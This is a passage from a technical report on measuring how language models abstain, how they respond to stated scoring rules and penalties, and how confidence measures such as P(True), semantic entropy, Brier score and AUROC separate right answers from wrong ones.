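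The last column of the table also suggests that the "don't know" replies reflected real uncertainty. In all six cases, accuracy on attempted problems was higher than accuracy without the option, so the models tended to reply "don't know" to problems on which they were less reliable. With the option, wrong answers fell on average from about 21% to 6% of all problems. At an error penalty of 1, the models still scored better without the option, but above a penalty of about 1.4 they scored better with it.

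Ling and colleagues also asked the models why they had abstained. The models could reply that the problem was too difficult for them or that it was objectively unanswerable, and they chose "unanswerable" in 94.6% to 100% of cases. Every one of these problems was answerable, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on a model's own explanation of an abstention. This result doesn't show that the models knew the answers, though. In these datasets "Unknown" means that the facts don't settle the matter, so a model that had mistakenly reached that conclusion would give the same explanation.

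The option did make the models decline some problems they could solve, which Ling and colleagues call "abstention inflation". But the share of such abstentions was probably well below what the 66% figure at first suggests. There is also reason for caution about the exact rates, because a partner company ran the commercial models on its own servers, and Ling and colleagues say this made them perform very differently from the public versions.

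### Where the effect arises

Ling and colleagues argue that the models work out the correct answer and then override it near the end of their processing. As one piece of evidence, they used a separate language model to judge whether each piece of written reasoning supported "True", "False" or neither. It failed to recover the correct label in 34.4% of cases without the "don't know" option and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the drop in accuracy.

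On the abandoned problems, however, the reasoning pointed to the correct label in 40.6% of cases and to the opposite label in 37.4%. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. So the reasoning doesn't show that the models had generally found the answer before they abstained.

In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, the premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone". If that means only one of the two, the claim that Jack is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that the premises didn't prove the claim and chose "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this as reasoning that reached the correct label, but the model never wrote the step that rules out a phone. Without the "Uncertain" option, it answered "False", but it would have given the same answer if it had merely failed to find a proof.

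Further evidence comes from Ling and colleagues, who applied a *logit lens* to three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B. This method reads a model's internal state after each layer as if that layer were the last and calculates which word the model would produce. Adding the option raised the score for "Unknown" mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. In those layers, the log-odds of "Unknown" against the other two labels rose by 13.9 in the version trained on example instructions and responses, 4.7 in the base version, and 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

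A rise is unsurprising, because only the prompt with the option contained the word "Unknown" and an instruction for when to use it. The method also did not test whether the middle layers contained the correct answer. Ling and colleagues infer that they did from the absence of an earlier rise and from the models' success when asked again. The difference between the three versions is more informative, because all of them received the same pair of prompts. It suggests that instruction tuning (training on example instructions and responses) strengthens the tendency to choose "Unknown".

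In tests on four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model, the instruction-tuned versions were more accurate than the base versions. They also abstained more in the two smallest sizes, but this difference mostly disappeared in the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an effect measured on a small model will be as large on a bigger one from the same family.

### When the correct option is missing

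In the work described so far, "Unknown" was always a wrong choice. Kim and Jung (2026) studied the opposite case, in which abstaining is always right, in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions and let models choose one of the remaining nine or reply ABSTAIN. They dropped 119 of the 1,237 questions because the answer key looked wrong or another option could also be correct. One dropped question, about the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, listed both 1:04 and 15:60 as options.

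A model might choose an invalid option simply because it can't do the mathematics. To exclude such cases, Kim and Jung looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test. They offered 4 points for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducted 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong answer. They also compared three instructions at a penalty of 1:

- **Score only:** choose the reply with the highest expected score.
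- **Unsure:** "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN."
- **None correct:** "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN."

The table shows how often each model chose an invalid option. The three penalty columns all use the "none correct" instruction.

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Score only, penalty 1 | Unsure, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
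| GPT-5-nano | 15.2% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% | 32.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13.5% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 22.8% |

Changing the instruction moved the rate by 8 to 30 points, while changing the penalty moved it by at most 1.5 points. For three of the six models, the "unsure" instruction was no better than the scoring rule alone. A model that has solved the problem correctly may not be unsure of anything, so the instruction needs to cover the case where the model's answer isn't on the list.

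The small effect of the penalty is weaker evidence than it seems. Because a correct answer earned 4 points, the three penalties correspond to an L of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and to thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. At all three thresholds, an ideal model would abstain when it assigns almost no probability to any option and answer when it assigns 90% to one, so even this model would have changed few of its replies as the penalty varied.

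Some errors remained under the best instruction. In one example, GPT-5-mini calculated the sum of a series as about 1.58198 and chose 1.581. When that option was removed, it made the same calculation and chose 1.618 as the closest. Kim and Jung did not offer ABSTAIN in the original version of the questions, so their results don't show how many false abstentions each instruction would cause.

The wording of the option can matter more in medical questions than it did in the logic problems. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer to medical questions with one of three abstention options. On difficult clinical cases with three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" more than 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Choosing at random would give 25%. "None of the Above" may be the best answer even for a model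 that knows the diagnosis, because the diagnosis isn't listed, while "I don't know" describes the model's own knowledge.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight recent models on 194 questions from Arctic research. They offered "I abstain from answering" as an option, both with the correct answer listed and with it removed. With the correct answer listed, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Some models can therefore abstain often on four-option questions, but Wilcox and colleagues did not test the models without the abstention option, so they could not measure how much abstention it caused.

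They call every abstention false if the correct answer was listed, even if the model didn't know it. Judging by their figures, when the correct answer was listed, Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it attempted and Terra on about 52%. Astra may have declined many questions that it would have got wrong, so 63% is an upper limit on its rate of false abstentions as this report defines them.

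### Measuring the effect of the offer

To find out what an offer of abstention does, an evaluator can run the same questions with and without it:

1. Ask every question in a new conversation without the offer, and instruct the model to give its best answer.
2. Ask every question again in a new conversation with the offer. Keep the generation settings, the grader and the rest of the prompt the same.
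3. Match the two replies to each question. If the model abstained with the offer but was right without it, count a possible false abstention. If it was wrong without the offer, count an avoided error.
4. Report accuracy over all questions for both runs, coverage, accuracy on attempts, and the number of possible false abstentions.
5. Run a set of unanswerable questions with the same offer, to check that the model abstains when it should.

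Zong and colleagues varied this procedure by asking for a best guess after each abstention. The table gives results per 100 PopQA questions, calculated from their reported rates.

| | GPT-5 mini, no mention | GPT-5 mini, permission | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, no mention | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 45.3 | 22.6 | 55.5 | 47.5 |
| Wrong | 51.7 | 6.4 | 44.4 | 22.9 |
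| Abstained | 3.0 | 71.0 | 0.1 | 29.6 |
| Abstained, but best guess was right | – | 25.7 | – | 9.3 |

Allowing GPT-5 mini to answer "don't know" halved its accuracy but also removed nearly nine-tenths of its errors. About 36% of its abstentions were false, compared with 31% for Gemini. Allowing the reply improves GPT-5 mini's score if the error penalty is above 0.5, and Gemini's if it is above 0.37.

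On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can correct the count of possible false abstentions for lucky guesses. If each question has m options and the model gets a share p of the abandoned questions right when "don't know" is not offered, the estimated share it knew is (mp − 1)/(m − 1). This assumes that the model was equally likely to pick any option when it didn't know the answer. With four options, for example, a p of 66% would imply that it knew about 55% of the answers to the abandoned questions.

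## Telling the model how it will be scored

A prompt that only permits "I don't know" doesn't specify how confident the model should be before it answers. The evaluator can instead state the scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an *open rubric* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper.

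Under a closed rubric, a model must infer from the question alone how serious an error would be. A made-up meaning for an acronym does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for an elevator could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues compare the model with a student, who knows whether a question is part of an exam and how wrong answers are marked. A stated rule lets one model adapt to different penalties. It also makes the score easier to interpret, because a model that guesses too often has failed to follow its instructions rather than misjudged an unstated penalty.

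The rule can take the form of an error penalty or a reward for abstaining. These sample rules could follow the question about Mohammed Racim:

| Form | Sample rule | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | A right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses 3 points, and "I don't know" scores 0. | 75% |
| Abstention reward | A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and "I don't know" scores 0.75. | 75% |
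| No penalty | Only right answers score, so guess if you are unsure. | 0% |

The penalty and the reward in the table are the same rule on different scales. Kalai and colleagues mainly used the reward because they consider it easier to understand. Their prompt also states the threshold: "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%." If a prompt lists only the points, the model has to work out the threshold itself, so a failure may partly reflect poor arithmetic.

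### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using default settings. They asked each question without a rule and with stated thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9). They also tested a simple way to reduce made-up answers:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
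2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

At a stated threshold of 0%, where abstaining can't help, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The table gives scores in points per 100 questions, first without the two-answer method and then with it.

| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
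|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With no stated rule, the method lowered every model's accuracy (the L = 0 column), so a developer competing on an accuracy leaderboard would not use it. But it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of questions, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

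With a stated scoring rule, the method raised every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. The small gains at L = 0 show that a developer can adapt the method to a rule the system can read, and so no longer has to choose between fewer errors and a higher headline score. These gains come from picking the better of two answers, so they aren't evidence that abstaining can raise accuracy.

The penalty accounts for much of the benefit. At L = 1, the method improved all four scores even when the prompt didn't state the rule. Stating the rule added 3 to 20 points for models that answered only once. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answering twice without a stated rule worked better than answering once with it.

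The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not enough. Without the two-answer method, their scores ranged from −5 to −31 at L = 3 and from −101 to −150 at L = 9. All four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Gemini 3 Pro's score of −150 means it got at least a sixth of the questions wrong, despite being told to abstain unless it was at least 90% sure.

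Telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty can also change their ranking. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy on SimpleQA, 21.8% to 20.2%. GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per 100 than it had without a stated scoring rule and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of its original abstentions were false, meaning that it answered those questions correctly when told to guess.

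### Twelve small open models

More abstention doesn't necessarily mean that a model is following the threshold. Moon tested this on the 12 small open models mentioned earlier, which are three training stages each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The 1,000 short factual questions came from PopQA and TriviaQA, and all had answers. Moon used the wording of Kalai and colleagues and greedy decoding.

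On half of the questions, Moon also added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The line's effect was about as large at the other thresholds as at t = 75%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. If the models had followed the rule, abstention would have stayed the same or risen.

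An abstention rate of 93% had little room to rise, but Moon also tested four other open models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions when the prompt included the line. The higher threshold raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points. Rephrasing the rule had a larger effect on abstention. At t = 75%, three other wordings of the same rule, without the line, gave average abstention rates of 10%, 24% and 35%.

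Without the line, all 12 versions scored between −108 and −23 points per 100 questions at t = 75%, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Some versions abstained often and others almost never, so the negative scores have more than one cause. A larger model, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, scored +33 under the same rule.

Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. A model that estimates an 80% chance of being right should answer at t = 75% and decline at t = 90%. If a model declines a question at one threshold, it should also decline it at every higher threshold. An evaluator can check this without knowing the model's estimate or the correct answer.

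Over five thresholds from 50% to 99%, the models violated this pattern on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40.1%. Moon points out that stating a threshold might change a model's estimate, so a reversal is not necessarily a mistake. A model can also pass the check without following the rule, for example by declining every question.

### Giving the model the probability

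A model can fail to follow the rule because it has a poor estimate of its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare the estimate with the threshold. To test only the comparison, Moon supplied the probability. For each of 50 questions, the prompt showed the model's own earlier answer, stated a probability between 20% and 95% that it was correct, and gave the scoring rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of t = 50% and abstain at t = 90%.

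Moon calculated how much a model's tendency to answer fell between t = 50% and t = 90% when the stated probability lay between those thresholds. He then subtracted the change in cases where the probability lay outside them, since the decision should stay the same there. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one whose decisions don't depend on the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

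The measure gives low scores to models that switch gradually between answering and abstaining. Such a model can score only 0.22 even if it switches at the right thresholds. But the tested models also switched at the wrong points. As t rose from 50% to 90%, the stated probability at which answering and abstaining were equally likely rose only from 55% to 68% for the final version of OLMo 3, and it fell for Tulu 3.

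Some models did better when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of showing a real one. The Tulu 3 versions scored 0.30 to 0.51 this way, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 on real questions. One reason may be that on real questions, Tulu 3 gave its own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. Success in this test didn't carry over to ordinary questions, where a model has to judge its own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on real questions with a supplied probability, but on ordinary questions, raising t from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

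### Applying the threshold outside the model

Software can make the comparison instead. Moon told each model to answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether its answer was correct. *P(True)* is the probability the model assigns to replying "true". Without adjustment, P(True) was a poor guide, and answering whenever it exceeded 75% gave an average score of −40 points per 100 questions.

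Moon therefore recalibrated P(True), using graded questions to estimate how often answers with a given value were correct. The software returned an answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold t, so coverage can't rise as t rises. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line. Scores are in points per 100 questions, calculated from Moon's rounded results.

| Threshold | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Coverage, external threshold | Score, "I abstain" line | Score, external threshold |
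|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 50%, probably because it allowed more answers, not because it picked better ones. At 75% the difference could be due to chance, and at 90% the external threshold scored barely higher than declining every question. Answering exactly the questions the models got right would have scored about 47 at each threshold, so P(True) only partly separated those questions from the ones they got wrong.

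These results depend on recalibrating with the same kind of questions as the test. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the software answered 29% of the questions at t = 75% and scored −26, which was 28 points below the "I abstain" line. The same P(True) corresponded to a lower chance of a correct answer on PopQA than on TriviaQA. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the software was too cautious, but it still beat the line by 21 points at t = 50%.

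An evaluator using this method therefore needs graded questions that resemble those in the application. In a further test on OLMo 3, recalibrating with 200 graded questions was enough to beat always-abstain at t = 75%, but 100 was too few.

### Why the results differ between models

Frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but Moon's small models did not, although both studies used the same wording. The questions don't seem to explain the difference. Moon also ran the final versions of the four small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, and none abstained detectably more at t = 90% than at t = 75%. Abstention went from 88% to 86% for OLMo 3, 24% to 22% for Tulu 3, 18% to 20% for SmolLM3, and 11% to 12% for OLMo 2.

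Model size is a more plausible explanation. In three of the families that Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. But other studies suggest that the wording of the prompt matters for larger models too.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a method called RiskEval. The prompt stated a penalty of up to 100 for a wrong answer and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. At penalties of 10 or more, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 91%. GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%, and only 19% of its decisions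 about whether to answer were consistent with its stated confidence.

The prompt may be partly responsible. It listed a score for "ABSTAIN" but then told the model to "Provide your best answer". A second version added an instruction to abstain if the model wasn't confident enough but kept the conflicting instruction, and it made little difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the optimal threshold to the models' stated confidence levels. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the results of all ten models at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's score, divided by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But no model's score rose above 0, so declining every question would still have been better.

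Models can also abstain too much when the prompt states a confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice with four options. They prompted the model to estimate its chance of being right, without writing the estimate down, and to reply "5" if it was below a stated threshold. A reply of "5" meant asking an all-knowing model for advice.

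Abstention rose with the threshold, but Moon notes that GPT-4o already abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. Even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered every question. The offer of expert advice with no stated drawback may have made abstaining attractive.

The same prompt failed on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. This choice guaranteed that Gemma would abstain often at the highest threshold, so its results are weaker evidence that models follow thresholds in general.

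Kumaran and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's confidence affects whether it abstains when the prompt states no threshold. They estimated its confidence in each answer from its token probabilities in a run without an abstention option, and corrected the estimates using separate questions. When GPT-4o could abstain, it did so about half the time at 77% confidence, and more often at lower confidence.

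Researchers changed Gemma's internal activity by adding a pattern that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. But the researchers had derived the pattern partly from the model's preference for answering over abstaining, so some of this effect may come from changing that preference directly.

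### Penalties and rewards

Zong and colleagues varied the points for each kind of reply separately. If a right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b and an abstention earns g, the threshold is (b + g)/(a + b). The table applies this formula to the point values they gave GPT-5 mini on PopQA. They again asked for a best guess after each abstention.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
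|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold had almost no effect, although it raised the threshold from 70% to 99.4%. Raising the abstention reward had a large effect, but not as large as it should have been, because a model that maximizes its score would never answer when an abstention earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all matters more than the size of the reward. This would also explain why raising the reward barely affected his small models when the prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording.

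Zong and colleagues' full prompt, I-CALM, combines the points in the first row with a request for a confidence level and five general principles, such as "Always tell the truth". GPT-5 mini attempted 56% of the questions with this prompt, 76% without the points, and 68% without the principles. Without the request for a confidence level, it attempted only 25% and withheld many more right answers. General advice about honesty therefore had a larger effect on the model's caution than a hundredfold increase in the penalty.

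At the same coverage, I-CALM separated right from wrong answers better with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B than withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence did. It did slightly worse than that method with GPT-5 mini.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train the final version of OLMo 3 to follow a threshold stated in the prompt, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions and thresholds of 50% and 90%. The training taught the model to answer when its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold and to reply "I don't know" otherwise. In a follow-up, Moon used thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The table shows coverage on 1,000 test questions and marks the thresholds used in training.

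| Threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% (trained) | 68% |
| 50% | 31% (trained) | 27% (trained) | 36% |
| 60% | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 0% (trained) | 0.1% (trained) | 1% |

After training on two thresholds, the model answered fewer questions at a 30% threshold than at 50%, although the rule requires more answers at the lower threshold. Training on four thresholds, with 50% more examples, corrected the order. Moon ran this version only once, and it failed a test specified in advance because its decisions at new thresholds didn't match the external threshold closely enough. Neither version clearly beat always abstaining at t = 75%.

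The trained behaviour was also fragile. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised coverage at t = 75% to about 93% in both versions, leaving few abstentions, even though the instruction did not change the scoring.

The same training on two thresholds worked better for Qwen2.5-7B. Its score at the untrained 75% threshold rose from −5 to +9 points per 100 questions. This result comes from one training run and 500 test questions, so it shows only that the failure on OLMo 3 may not apply to every model.

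Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. According to Moon's review, one attempt stated the threshold in the prompt, but the model's decisions were insensitive to it. Another stated the penalty in the prompt, which had only a weak effect. Training a separate model for each penalty was more successful, and at high penalties those models beat an external threshold. But an evaluator states the rule so that a single model can adapt to different penalties, and training separate models doesn't achieve this.

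### When users don't state a threshold

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely tell it how sure it should be before answering, so a model could do well under stated rules and still guess too often in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to real use. They add that a closed rubric with a penalty suited to each context could test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error is, although assessing different harms is difficult.

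They come closest to answering the objection when they compare tests of models with exams. People guess more in an exam than in everyday life because they know which situation they are in. Current accuracy tests reward guessing without giving models that information, so models are "always in exam mode". Stating the scoring rule lets a test reward guessing without encouraging it elsewhere.

This is a good argument for stating the scoring rule in tests that reward guessing. It doesn't show that a model will choose a sensible threshold when nobody gives it one. To measure that, an evaluator still needs to run the test without stating the rule and score it with a penalty for wrong answers that suits the intended use.

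A company that deploys a model can also state the threshold on its users' behalf, in the instructions that come before each conversation. A test that states the rule is the realistic one for that application. The evaluator should run it with the company's complete instructions, because an unrelated line, such as a request for short replies, can change how often the model abstains.

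## Asking for confidence and measuring disagreement

An evaluator can also collect an answer and a measure of uncertainty for every question, then replace the most uncertain answers with "don't know". The same replies can then be scored under any error penalty, because changing L only moves the cut-off. Moon's external threshold on P(True) worked this way. The resulting score describes the model and the cut-off together, not the replies a user would get from the model alone.

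### Three measures of uncertainty

The measure that takes the least compute is the model's stated confidence, which needs one reply and works with any model. For four-option questions, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and explains in the prompt that 25 means a random guess.

*P(True)*, which Moon used, requires a second step in which the model judges its own answer. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues studied the method in 2022 and found it fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. Many commercial models don't provide the token probabilities that *P(True)* relies on, so some researchers ask the model for a number in the second step instead.

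Disagreement requires several answers to the same question. The simplest version is the share of samples that match the model's original answer or its most common one. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, also takes account of how the remaining samples are spread. The evaluator groups the samples by meaning, so that "June 24, 1896" and "He was born on 24 June 1896" count as the same answer. If p_k is the share of samples in group k, the semantic entropy is

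SE = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Suppose that ten samples for the question about Mohammed Racim's date of birth fall into four groups:

| Group | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 24, 1896 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| March 3, 1901 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| May 9, 1889 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| I don't know | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, about 1.09. It would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all differed.

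The evaluator has to decide whether to count the "I don't know" reply when computing entropy. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) puts replies without a valid answer in a separate category, as the table does. Dropping that sample would lower the entropy to 0.85. Ten "I don't know" replies would have an entropy of 0, the same as ten identical dates, so low entropy indicates a confident answer only if the model gave an answer.

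Grouping replies can also hide disagreements that matter. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups replies whose numbers are similar enough. Two dates that differ only in the year could end up in the same group.

### Scoring the measures

The table below shows six invented answers with their stated confidence. The squared error is the square of the difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

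| Answer | Stated confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |
| 4 | 60% | Right | 0.16 |
| 5 | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |
| 6 | 20% | Wrong | 0.04 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared error, here 1.39/6, or 0.23. Lower is better. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model gives a confidence of p, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p = q, so a model can't improve its expected score by giving a confidence other than q. A model that picks at random among four options and gives a confidence of 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

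*Calibration error* compares stated confidence with accuracy among answers of similar confidence. The three answers at 90% were right 67% of the time, a gap of 0.23. The gap is 0.10 for the two answers at 60% and 0.20 for the one at 20%. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives (3 × 0.23 + 2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.20)/6, or about 0.18. When confidence levels vary more, the evaluator has to sort answers into ranges, and the result depends on the ranges chosen.

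A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error and Brier score, both 0. Calibration error also doesn't show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the table had stated 50% for all six answers, its calibration error would have fallen from 0.18 to 0, but the evaluator couldn't have used its confidence to choose among them. The Brier score would have risen slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25.

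*AUROC* measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table contains nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in five and ties in three, so the AUROC is 6.5/9, or 0.72. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also works for measures that aren't probabilities, such as semantic entropy with its sign reversed.

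An *accuracy-coverage curve* shows the accuracy and coverage at each confidence cut-off. Keeping all six answers gives 50% accuracy. Keeping only those with at least 60% confidence gives 60% accuracy at 83% coverage, and raising the cut-off to 90% gives 67% accuracy at 50% coverage.

An evaluator who wants to use the threshold t as the cut-off first has to recalibrate the confidence levels, as Moon did with P(True), even if they already rank the answers well. At an error penalty of 3, t is 75%, so without recalibration the evaluator would keep the three answers at 90% confidence. Two are right and one is wrong, so they score 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than declining all six.

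### How well stated confidence works

ConfidenceBench contains 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models on it three times each at temperature 1. The table shows some of the results.

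| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |

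Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than random guessing at 25% confidence. The ranking also depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a worse calibration error.

Even when asked to answer every question, GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. Across all models, most of these failures were on questions about books, and most of those were refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treated each failure as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving failures out would favor models that refuse difficult questions.

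More recent models can still be overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several of them 102 chart-reading questions each. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8%, but it got only 84.3% of the questions right. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 97.9%, close to its accuracy of 97.1%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, averaging 89.3% confidence with the same accuracy as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sánchez also had six models search collections of financial documents in which irrelevant files surrounded the evidence. They got between 68% and 81% of the answers right, and Sánchez reports that their stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong.

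Small models can be much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence on more than 90% of questions when simply asked for a percentage. A confidence cut-off can't separate these answers because they all have nearly the same confidence.

Stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the same answers presented as the model's own and as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were presented as the user's but as high as 60% when presented as the model's own. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the correct answer received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question.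 An evaluator who plans to use one model to check another's answers should therefore test that setup separately.

### Stated confidence compared with disagreement

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures on 99 TriviaQA questions. Its P(True) is a number the model states in a second call. Agreement is the share of three further samples that match the original answer.

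| | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 | Brier score, DeepSeek Flash | Brier score, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
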